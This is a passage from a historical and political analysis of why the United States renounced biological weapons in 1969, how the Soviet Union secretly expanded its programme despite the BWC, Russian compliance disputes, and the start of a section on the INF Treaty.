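The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the leading example for the low-value thesis. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and signed the treaty three years later. The usual explanation is that its generals had never found much use for the weapons. Much of the American record from 1969 has been declassified, so we can check what officials believed before the ban.

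### The arsenal

The American programme began in 1942. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked for 500,000 anthrax bombs in case Germany attacked Britain with germs, but the war ended before the factory in Indiana was ready to make them. In 1953 the United States built another plant, at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, for the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a fever that disables far more people than it kills. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a history of the programme, the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker writes that by the late 1960s the Army could fill bomblets and aircraft spray tanks with two lethal bacteria, three germs meant to incapacitate, and two toxins, poisons that living things produce.

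Doctrine had become more permissive during the 1950s. In 1950 the United States intended to use gas only in retaliation. From 1956, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*, the policy was to be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make American forces more effective. By 1969 Washington had ruled out using lethal germs first but had kept the option of using incapacitating ones first.

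The biological weapons programme was cheap. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year, when the whole defence budget was about $80 billion. He also said the stocks came to pounds rather than tons. He can't have been counting crop diseases, because the Army was replacing 16 tons of decaying wheat rust a year.

Secret trials had shown that these weapons could probably kill on a very large scale. On 20 nights in 1964, an attack aircraft over the Pacific released infectious bacteria upwind of caged monkeys on five tugboats spread over as much as 100 miles. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles across drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If it stayed that wide, it passed over about 1,900 square miles, enough to cover a large city and its suburbs.

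### The review of 1969

Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of both chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon ordered one on 28 May 1969 in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). Morton Halperin, who had helped write the 1961 definition of arms control, was among the staff who worked on the review for Henry Kissinger. The Pentagon delivered its contribution late, according to the State Department's list of the documents. It had produced two papers with opposite conclusions, and it stayed divided. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the whole biological arsenal, while Laird's civilian office wanted only defensive research.

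Nixon's science advisers doubted that germs would be much use in a war. Infected people take days to fall ill, so an army can't use germs to stop an attack. Lee DuBridge, the chief science adviser, thought an enemy's germs might take two weeks to incubate and that the United States would need two more to retaliate. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, pointed out that nobody knew how people would respond to the germs, and expected commanders to choose them only in rare circumstances. The United States could also use nuclear weapons to destroy any city. The National Security Council staff made much the same points in a top-secret summary that October, and concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

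On 30 October Kissinger questioned officials about the options. In the minutes of the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), only Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, argues for keeping lethal germs. He said they would be highly effective against civilians. Kissinger asked why the United States would need them in a war where it was already using nuclear weapons. Vannoy answered that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked how anyone could keep an epidemic there from spreading to Eastern Europe.

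Vannoy suggested an attack on an island as a use for incapacitating germs. The defenders would develop a high fever within two to four days and stay ill for a week or more. McRae replied that there was little data showing the germs would work well even there.

Vannoy's most interesting argument was that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. He was in effect conceding that biological weapons were marginal only while nuclear weapons were plentiful.

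The agencies finished their joint report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), on 10 November. A week later Kissinger told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research and just enough offensive work to guard against surprises.

Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of the 18 November meeting at which Nixon heard the arguments. General Wheeler first defended the programme, saying that it was cheap and helped to deter an attack, and that Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days but would take two or three years to reopen if it closed. But he also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear one, which left little use for its own biological weapons.

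DuBridge then questioned the value of retaliating with germs, and Wheeler gave way. "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW," he said, meaning biological and chemical warfare, and he asked only for a minimal defensive research programme. Laird added that biological weapons did not deter anyone. By the end, William Rogers, the secretary of state, said there was not much disagreement.

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he renounced every form of biological warfare, limited the programme to defensive research and asked Laird for a plan to dispose of the stocks. Scientists could still study offensive uses of germs where this was necessary to design defences.

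### Weighing the motives

Low military value and the availability of nuclear weapons have the best support in these records, and they form one explanation because officials thought biological weapons added little when nuclear weapons could do the same job faster and more reliably. The Joint Chiefs' initial defence of the programme is fairly weak evidence against this explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against the weapons, says in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the Chiefs disliked giving up anything and would have objected to a ban on fly swatters.

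The programme also had few defenders, which probably helps explain why Wheeler retreated so quickly. On 30 October Vannoy had said that the Chiefs would fight to keep their lethal chemical capability, but on 18 November no one said the same of biological weapons. Kissinger called the programme's low priority a form of "tacit arms control", because attention from senior officials can bring a neglected programme more money. But the United States was giving up existing weapons, a factory and 27 years of research. That makes biological weapons a better test of the low-value thesis than warheads on the seabed, which nobody had built.

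Laird also wanted to give up biological weapons to protect chemical weapons, which he thought necessary for deterrence. He complained to Nixon that people who opposed biological warfare also went after chemical warfare. Tucker suggests that Nixon also hoped to deflect criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. This seems likely, since Nixon and his advisers spent part of the same meeting working out how to ratify the Geneva Protocol and keep using tear gas. But both motives depend on biological weapons having low military value, because giving up one weapon to keep another makes sense only if the first is worth much less.

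Public revulsion mattered too. The day before the meeting, Laird told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, although people could support biological research. The National Security Council staff judged that keeping a full arsenal would do unacceptable political damage, partly because the programme would have to grow. But revulsion can't easily explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. If public anger had decided the matter, chemical weapons should have gone first, because the best-known scandal of the time involved nerve gas that had drifted from an Army test in Utah in 1968 and killed about 3,000 sheep.

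Meselson had a different argument. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland, he asked a colonel why the United States made anthrax, and the colonel said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so it had a strong interest in keeping mass destruction expensive. Continuing to develop a "poor man's atomic bomb" would show poorer countries how to threaten it.

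Meselson could put this to Kissinger directly, because they had become friends at Harvard. After Nixon's election, Kissinger asked him what he should do about chemical and biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Kissinger evidently took the point, since on 30 October he asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. But he left it out of the arguments he summarised for Nixon on 17 November, and the minutes of the next day's meeting don't mention it. He may have made the argument to Nixon in private, but without a record of that, it is hard to give the argument as much weight as Meselson does.

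### Why effective weapons could still be marginal

Nixon told the public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. The field trials had shown that the germs behaved fairly predictably, and none of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Tucker sees the renunciation as partly a misleading message to other countries that biological weapons were not worth the trouble.

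Officials mostly told one another in secret what the government said in public, which suggests that it wasn't only a message. The National Security Council staff also described germs as relatively unreliable and uncontrollable, and DuBridge told Nixon he was unsure about epidemics. Either the trial results had not reached these officials, or they didn't think tests on monkeys showed much about people.

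The secret papers include facts that Nixon left out. According to a footnote in the interagency report, which Mauroni reprints, tests suggested that commanders could control germs in anything short of a strategic attack. The National Security Council staff wrote that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. Nixon's statement therefore gave a one-sided account of what his government knew, and it would have suited him if it had led other governments to lose interest in the weapons.

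But a weapon can kill a great many people and still have little military value to a particular country. The trials showed that germs could probably devastate a city, but not that they would help a country that could already devastate the same city within half an hour. Germs might be worth a great deal to a poor country without nuclear weapons. In the inequality R > V + qH, the American nuclear arsenal kept V low, while the prospect of other countries getting cheap weapons of mass destruction made R high. So the desire to stop others from getting the weapons doesn't conflict with the low-value thesis, as long as value means value to the state that gives the weapon up.

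The harm from undetected cheating, H, is harder to reconcile with the idea that biological weapons were marginal. Cheating with a marginal weapon should do little damage, but the National Security Council staff thought that a secret biological attack could kill a large part of the American population without anyone knowing who was responsible. The staff concluded that the United States could do nothing about this apart from public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. Keeping its own biological weapons wouldn't have helped, because it couldn't have retaliated against an unidentified attacker.

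### The toxin decision

Nixon did not specifically mention toxins in his November announcement. Toxins such as botulinum are lifeless chemicals made by bacteria. As weapons, they looked better than germs in at least one way, because they act within hours rather than days. They also don't spread from person to person, and they can cover a larger area than the same amount of most other chemical weapons.

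Officials met to discuss toxins on 29 January 1970. Vannoy thought that toxins might be "the best thing we have", though he admitted that the armed forces had paid them little attention. McRae was less impressed, arguing that masks gave good protection, sunlight broke toxins down, and a commander who wanted to retaliate would do better with a nerve agent that could get through the skin. The whole American stock was less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, which the agencies described as a token capability.

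Nixon could keep the right to make any toxin, keep only the right to make toxins that chemists could produce without bacteria, or renounce all toxins. Admiral Thomas Moorer, one of the Joint Chiefs, wanted the first option. Kissinger, DuBridge and Laird's deputy, David Packard, preferred to allow only synthetic toxins, although nobody could yet make useful ones in quantity. Kissinger worried that if Nixon gave up one chemical weapon, people would ask why he didn't give up the others. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to renounce all toxins, and Nixon sided with them against the Pentagon and Kissinger.

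Meselson believes the reason was Nixon's concern for his credibility. He had written a paper for Kissinger with a section on that subject, built around an editorial in which a newspaper asked how Nixon could renounce other weapons and then accept botulism. Kissinger later told him that this was the only part that mattered to Nixon. Meselson gave this account at 94, more than 50 years after the event, but the official papers partly support it. Kissinger had warned in January that critics would call the November announcement a "grandstand play" if the government kept making weapons from bacteria.

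The low-value thesis explains the toxin decision less well than the decision on germs. On military grounds alone, Nixon could have taken Kissinger's advice and kept the possibility of a useful weapon, but he seems to have given it up mainly to protect his credibility. He was still giving up very little, because the stocks were tiny, nerve gas could do the same job, and nobody knew whether synthetic toxins would ever work well. Meselson recalls that nobody cared much about toxins.

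### From the British draft to the BWC

Britain had ended its offensive biological programme in the 1950s. In 1968 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, without waiting for agreement on gas. This negotiating strategy relied on the low perceived value of biological weapons. British diplomats argued that some governments thought they might need gas in a future war, if only to answer a gas attack, but that few thought they might need biological weapons.

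The British draft of July 1969 had little support at first. The Soviet Union and many other countries wanted to ban gas and germs together, and they feared that a separate treaty on germs would make gas look acceptable. In March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's renunciation, Moscow reversed its position and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The superpowers presented identical drafts that August. Governments began signing the BWC in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

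Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. They had nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use, and they agreed to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The treaty doesn't ban research. Because the ban depends on purpose, the same tank of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine factory and illegal in a weapons plant, which makes the treaty very hard to verify.

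The British draft provided for no routine inspections, but it still had more verification than the final treaty. If a country said it had been attacked with biological weapons, the UN Secretary-General would have investigated. The superpowers' text dropped these investigations, along with the ban on use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, and left members to complain to the Security Council.

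American officials knew they would be able to check very little. Vannoy had said in October 1969 that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether a country could produce biological weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Nixon had promised to seek "necessary safeguards" in the British draft, but he accepted a treaty with fewer safeguards than the draft.

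He could do so because the United States had already given up the weapons. At the same meeting in October, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would matter less if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that the United States could then support a treaty for whatever it would get in return. After November 1969, V was close to zero, so any restraint by other countries was a gain, even if many of them cheated.

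So for the United States the BWC was about as shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, as a treaty can be, because it required almost nothing that Nixon hadn't already ordered. The American case is therefore good evidence about why a government gives up a weapon by itself, but much weaker evidence about what rivals can get one another to give up. But according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the renunciation was also supposed to help win Senate approval of both the Geneva Protocol and a ban on biological weapons, though the Senate approved neither during Nixon's first term.

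The disclosure problem became important later, when negotiators tried to add inspections to the BWC. The United States abandoned those talks in 2001, partly out of concern for its drug companies' secrets. Meselson thinks the industry's trade association had assumed its members would object. Roy Vagelos, a former head of Merck, told him that Merck would have welcomed visits to its factories, because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories. Vagelos was speaking for only one company, and by then the talks had collapsed.

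### Why 1969, and what could settle it

The American record is consistent with low military value being necessary for giving up biological weapons, since nearly everyone involved thought the United States could do without them. But low value wasn't sufficient. Biological weapons had been redundant beside nuclear weapons for at least a decade before 1969, and successive presidents had kept funding them. Wheeler recalled that the National Security Council had last considered the subject under Eisenhower. The policy changed in 1969 because Vietnam and the dead sheep had made chemical and biological weapons a political problem, and because Laird wanted to save the chemical ones.

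The war plans of the 1960s would be the best test of military value. If planners had assigned biological weapons to few or no targets, that would be stronger evidence of low value than anything officials said in a meeting. The two Pentagon papers would show whether the disagreement was about the results of the field trials or about what a nuclear power needs. The Joint Chiefs' files from early November might show whether General Wheeler retreated because he had changed his mind or because he had already lost the argument.

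Nixon's personal motives will be harder to establish. The Nixon Library's *chemical biological warfare* (2023), a guide to its files, lists seven folders on chemical weapons, biological weapons and toxins, and four more on NSSM 59. Notes by Kissinger or Nixon on Meselson's papers would help show whether the "poor man's atomic bomb" argument influenced them. But Nixon did not start recording his conversations until February 1971, so there is no tape of his discussions with Kissinger in the week before the announcement.

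## Whether Moscow also saw biological weapons as marginal

At the end of 1971, a few months after the superpowers had presented identical drafts of the BWC, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, statement to the US Congress, 2014). The Soviet Union signed the BWC the following April, and its programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975.

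The American record shows only that the United States considered biological weapons marginal. If Soviet leaders valued them highly, the BWC is not a case of two rivals giving up weapons that both considered marginal.

### The programme after 1971

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since 1928. After 1971 the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health all ran facilities for the programme, and a new organisation called Biopreparat did much of the research. Biopreparat was nominally civilian, and the country's large industry for making medicines and food supplements from microbes gave it a plausible cover, but it secretly reported to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff. Together these organisations had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea.

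At least seven or eight of the facilities were mobilisation plants, meant to start production only if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. Leitenberg estimates they could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order. The American stocks Nixon gave up were tiny by comparison. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested and proved 13 agents, along with systems for delivering them.

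*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. The book under review is the fullest history of the programme, published in 2012 by the American researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, say only that the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Any total depends on whom one counts, since Biopreparat worked on defences against germs as well as on weapons.

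The sources are poor for such a large programme. Russia keeps the official archives closed and has made it a crime to reveal information about the old offensive work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas therefore relied on interviews with about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book by the Federation of American Scientists. Researchers obtained some Central Committee papers in 2006, but these date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision to expand.

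The scientists also knew little about high policy, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions or how the General Staff meant to use the weapons. The two historians disagree on some dates. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971. He says the programme's first defector left in March 1989, while Leitenberg says October 1989.

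### Why the leadership expanded it

In the late 1960s, Soviet generals seem to have viewed biological weapons much as American generals did. Zilinskas thinks most of the Defence Ministry's highest officials had come to see nuclear weapons as far superior. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, later claimed that the military command had considered closing the biological weapons programme because it achieved so little. Its results were poor partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s understood molecular biology.

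Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist rising quickly in both the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, wanted to close the gap with the West. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed to use the new biology for weapons to defend itself. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector, knew of this memorandum only from friends at the Academy. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said it, but several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in biological weapons and used them to get money and influence.

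Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the biological weapons programme since the 1950s and needed a way to save it. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought such weapons were useless to a country with so many nuclear weapons, and the American renunciation may have strengthened their case. Genetic engineering let him concede that the existing weapons were disappointing while arguing that much better ones were coming and that the Americans might get them first.

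Nearly all the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the expansion, but scientists may overrate other scientists' influence. Brezhnev took little interest in military details, and his Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the Defence Ministry, so Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had to persuade the General Staff.

The General Staff was probably easy to persuade, because it tended to copy American military technology. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet planner, said after the Cold War that chemical weapons had lost their significance beside nuclear ones, but that Moscow could not let the United States have the better chemical arsenal. If Soviet planners thought about biological weapons the same way, they could have wanted them without expecting to gain much by using them.

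Many Soviet officials also believed, or at least said, that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had closed. But Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money for weapons, and few people in Moscow could contradict it.

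### The American deception

From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971. It ended by the middle of that year, about six months before the Central Committee approved the expansion.

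Leitenberg calls the deception operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the BWC. He bases this on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. The Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence because they start 15 years later. The FAS summary of the 2012 book is more cautious and allows that the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held.

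They had reasons to believe it without help from a double agent. In August 1967 a secret Soviet decree reviewed evidence of an extensive American programme, which was real at the time, and called for matching preparations. The deception may have made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue that the Americans had stopped, but even without it Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have had their own reasons for wanting a larger programme.

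### How much the weapons were worth to Moscow

The size of the programme suggests that Soviet leaders valued the weapons highly. They also kept mobilisation plants ready for a major war, and they risked wrecking their relations with the West by breaking a treaty for more than 15 years.

But a large workforce is a better measure of a programme's political support than of its military value. Cross and Carus find that influential scientific advisers persuaded several governments to start biological weapons programmes with only vague ideas about how an army would use the results. Some of these programmes looked for a military purpose after they had begun. If Ovchinnikov mainly wanted laboratories, many of the 65,000 jobs may reflect his skill at getting funding rather than the generals' demand for biological weapons.

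The delivery systems also suggest that Moscow did not value biological weapons highly. The Soviet military had spray tanks for medium bombers, and bombs that scattered smaller bomblets. These could reach Europe and China, but Alaska was the only part of the United States, the main enemy, within their range. Designers worked on putting bomblets on a long-range missile but never completed or tested the system.

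There is so little evidence of a plan for using biological weapons that the Soviet military may never have had a doctrine for them, according to Cross and Carus. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about their Cold War strategy. Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" does not appear in either of the two volumes of results.

Secrecy may explain this silence. The programme was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and only a few officers on the General Staff knew of it. Planners who had never heard of the weapons couldn't write a doctrine for them. The treaty may therefore have made the weapons less useful to Moscow even though Moscow broke it, because a secret arsenal can't deter anyone and an army can't easily train to use weapons that most of its officers don't know exist. Price and Tannenwald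 made a similar point about the taboo on gas.

Former weapons scientists, whom the generals had deliberately kept uninformed, could only guess how the General Staff meant to use biological weapons. Perhaps the weapons were meant for survivors of a nuclear war, or for the defenders of ports and airfields that Soviet troops wanted to capture intact. A significant number of the scientists said the target was China. After the border fighting of 1969, the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West, and it worried about facing a huge army along a border of more than 4,000 kilometres. Zilinskas suggests that nuclear weapons might not have been an efficient way to counter that threat, and that using them would have carried serious political risks. If the scientists and Zilinskas are right, biological weapons were harder to replace for the Soviet Union than for the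 United States.

In 1971, Soviet leaders probably did not value their existing biological weapons very much, but they valued what the weapons might become. Genetic engineering was still two years away, so the Central Committee was paying for a technology that barely existed. In 1990, after nearly two decades of work, the Soviet stockpile still consisted of germs that had not been genetically modified. From November 1986 onwards, the Politburo discussed a proposal to destroy the stockpile and keep the rest of the programme. That proposal makes more sense if the government wanted to be able to make the weapons later than if it expected to need them soon.

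### Signing without giving up

Moscow violated the BWC from its first day, so the treaty doesn't refute the necessity version of the low-value thesis. It even fits that version, because the United States thought biological weapons marginal and stopped making them, while the Soviet Union hoped for more from them and didn't stop. But the Soviet violations also mean that the treaty can't be the leading example of cooperation between rivals.

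The thesis is weaker if Soviet leaders thought the weapons marginal but let the programme grow because scientists and a few generals wanted it. Low military value would then have been enough to get Moscow to sign the treaty but not to comply with it. Officials whose budgets and careers depend on a weapon can keep it going after the army stops needing it, especially if few others in the government know it exists.

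Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why even a weapon of modest value might have been worth cheating for. In that model, a deal holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where S is what the cheat forfeits when the other side finds out, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet produced a weapon. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.1, k = 1 and S = 10, a deal on a weapon worth G = 20 held even when τ was zero. But Nixon had already given up American biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and he was not going to bring them back if Moscow cheated. This made S much smaller. If S falls to 2, the temptation is still 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, while the left-hand side is only 0.2 + 1.8τ. The deal now needs at least a 44% chance of detection, and the BWC offered almost none.

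Moscow also stood to lose the Western credits and technology it wanted. But Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would accept these from the capitalists "for a while" and continue its military programmes. He may have been reassuring hardliners who disliked the improvement in relations. Still, signing a treaty and secretly breaking it would have suited a policy of accepting Western help while continuing those programmes.

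The American assumption that Moscow had little reason to cheat helped excuse a treaty without inspections. How much difference the assumption made is unclear, since Moscow would probably have refused inspectors anyway, and the realistic alternative was no treaty. But Washington judged the weapons by their value to the United States, although the risk of cheating depended on their value to the Soviet Union. Gray complained of the same habit in the SALT talks.

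The mistake lasted a long time. FAS quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who called American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed people living nearby. This was a strong sign of a violation, but Western governments had no way to prove it. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council later called the failure to assess the programme accurately the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

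The Soviet case also shows that a judgement of low value can go out of date. American officials in 1969 were mostly assessing the germs they had, while Ovchinnikov was promising ones that nobody had made yet. The treaty was written to cover such germs too, since it bans biological weapons whatever their origin or method of production.

Cross and Carus doubt that better technology is usually the reason states want biological weapons. They count about two dozen countries that have had programmes since 1900. The number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the BWC took effect, and has fallen since, even though biology has advanced enormously. They think most governments still see little military use for germs. The Soviet expansion is a very large exception to this pattern, and it began with the expectation of a breakthrough rather than with a proven weapon.

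### Denial, admission and the failed inspections

Pasechnik had directed one of the main Soviet research institutes, and after he defected to Britain in 1989 he told British and American officials what he knew. In March 1990, by Leitenberg's dating, the two governments made a joint formal diplomatic protest, asking Moscow to end its biological weapons programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Shevardnadze, as many as 15 times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers prove he knew about it. Meanwhile, he signed the agreement with President Bush to cut chemical weapons.

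In those two years Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in tanks and heavy missiles, so he can hardly have kept the biological programme because he thought it more valuable than those weapons. Leitenberg instead stresses his political weakness. The Warsaw Pact was collapsing, food was short in Moscow, several republics wanted independence, and Gorbachev had turned to hardliners for support. Soviet military officials also habitually lied to him about the programme. Another possible reason for his silence is that scrapping biological weapons, unlike scrapping surplus missiles, would have meant admitting that his country had been breaking a treaty since 1975.

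In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme and that the work had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. More scientists defected, and the United States and Britain said the work was still going on that September.

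That same month, the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open the Defence Ministry's biological facilities to American and British visitors. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks broke off in 1996. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but Yeltsin had lost interest. In 2014 Leitenberg reported that the ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

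The West made much more progress with American and European aid programmes, which helped Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities switch to civilian work. The people who ran the programmes could see for themselves that the switch had happened. Civilian institutes that had lost their state funding had a good deal to gain from foreign visitors. The military laboratories had less to gain and more to hide, even if only the evidence of what they had done before 1992.

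### Accusations since 2012

American findings about Russia have become much firmer. In 2012 the State Department called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its BWC obligations, as the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* noted. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) stated that Russia maintains an offensive programme and had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It also judged that Russia could produce and deploy biological weapons for a range of military purposes.

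The published evidence is weaker than the finding. It covers expensive renovations at a military institute that once turned viruses into weapons, yearly Russian declarations that reported "nothing new", and a law against disclosing the Soviet programme. A secretive ministry that worked only on defences might behave similarly, though it could easily show that its work was defensive by letting visitors in. The two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024.

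Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has denied even what Yeltsin admitted, and its official position is that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In 2021 the Russian foreign ministry dismissed that year's American report as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Putin's own interest in biological weapons is unclear. In a 2012 article he listed "genetic" weapons among future arms that he expected to rival nuclear ones in effect. The list also included geophysical and "psychophysical" weapons, so it may have been more speculation than plan.

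Moscow makes accusations too. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Russia's defence ministry said newly declassified American documents showed that Ukraine had violated the BWC. The ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied dangerous diseases. But public health laboratories also study such diseases, which the treaty allows, so the map can't show that anyone was making weapons.

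In October 2026 Russian news outlets reported that a 28-year-old researcher at an anti-plague institute in Siberia had died of plague after a laboratory accident. Russian officials said that she had died of pneumonia and that tests had found none of the microbes she worked with. Young's *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (2026) reported that the World Health Organization had asked why the authorities monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. Russia's anti-plague institutes once supported the Soviet weapons programme, but nobody has produced evidence linking this death to weapons. ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026) reported that the United States had sent Russia a démarche asking for more information. The United States could do little more because the BWC has no inspectors.

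## Whether the INF Treaty removed missiles that mattered

The INF Treaty is a harder test for the low-value thesis than the BWC. The superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty, many of them only a few years old, while inspectors from the other side watched. If either government thought those missiles were central to its defence, then low military value is not necessary for cooperation.

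### The missiles

In 1976, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with a range of about 5,000 km and three nuclear warheads that could each hit a separate target. It could reach all of Western Europe. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the Soviet Union also kept 162 SS-20s east of the Urals to threaten China.

The older Soviet missiles aimed at Europe had one warhead each and were much less accurate than the new ones, so there was an obvious military case for replacing them. But the generals seem to have had little part in the decision to do so. Vitaly Kataev, who worked on defence industry for the Central Committee, said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made it without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road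 to INF*, which cites him, also describes General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 that undercut the idea of fighting a nuclear war in Europe. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 km a day, but the studies found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50 and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning.

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. Of these, 108 were Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that could fly 1,800 km in roughly ten minutes. The other 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles, which had a range of 2,500 km but flew at about the speed of an airliner, so they could take nearly three hours to arrive. European leaders feared that an American president would not risk New York to save Bonn. Missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory were supposed to make the American promise to defend Western Europe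 more believable.

| Missile | Owner | Range (km) | Warheads each | Deployed, November 1987 | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 5,000 | 3 | 405 | 654 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | 2,000 | 1 | 65 | 149 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 900 | 1 | 220 | 718 |
| SS-23 (Oka) | Soviet Union | 400, as tested | 1 | 167 | 239 |
| Pershing II | United States | 1,800 | 1 | 120 | 234 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | 2,500 | 1 | 309 | 443 |
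| Pershing IA | United States | 780 | 1 | 0 | 169 |

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 86 of two other types, and the United States destroyed 846. The gap was proportionally wider for warheads on deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, at 1,280 Soviet warheads to 429 American ones.

### From the zero proposal to a separate deal

Under its two-track decision, NATO would deploy the missiles from 1983 unless negotiations with Moscow made them unnecessary. Soviet leaders saw the plan as a dangerous escalation. According to the National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified documents, some in Moscow felt that after NATO's decision they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan.

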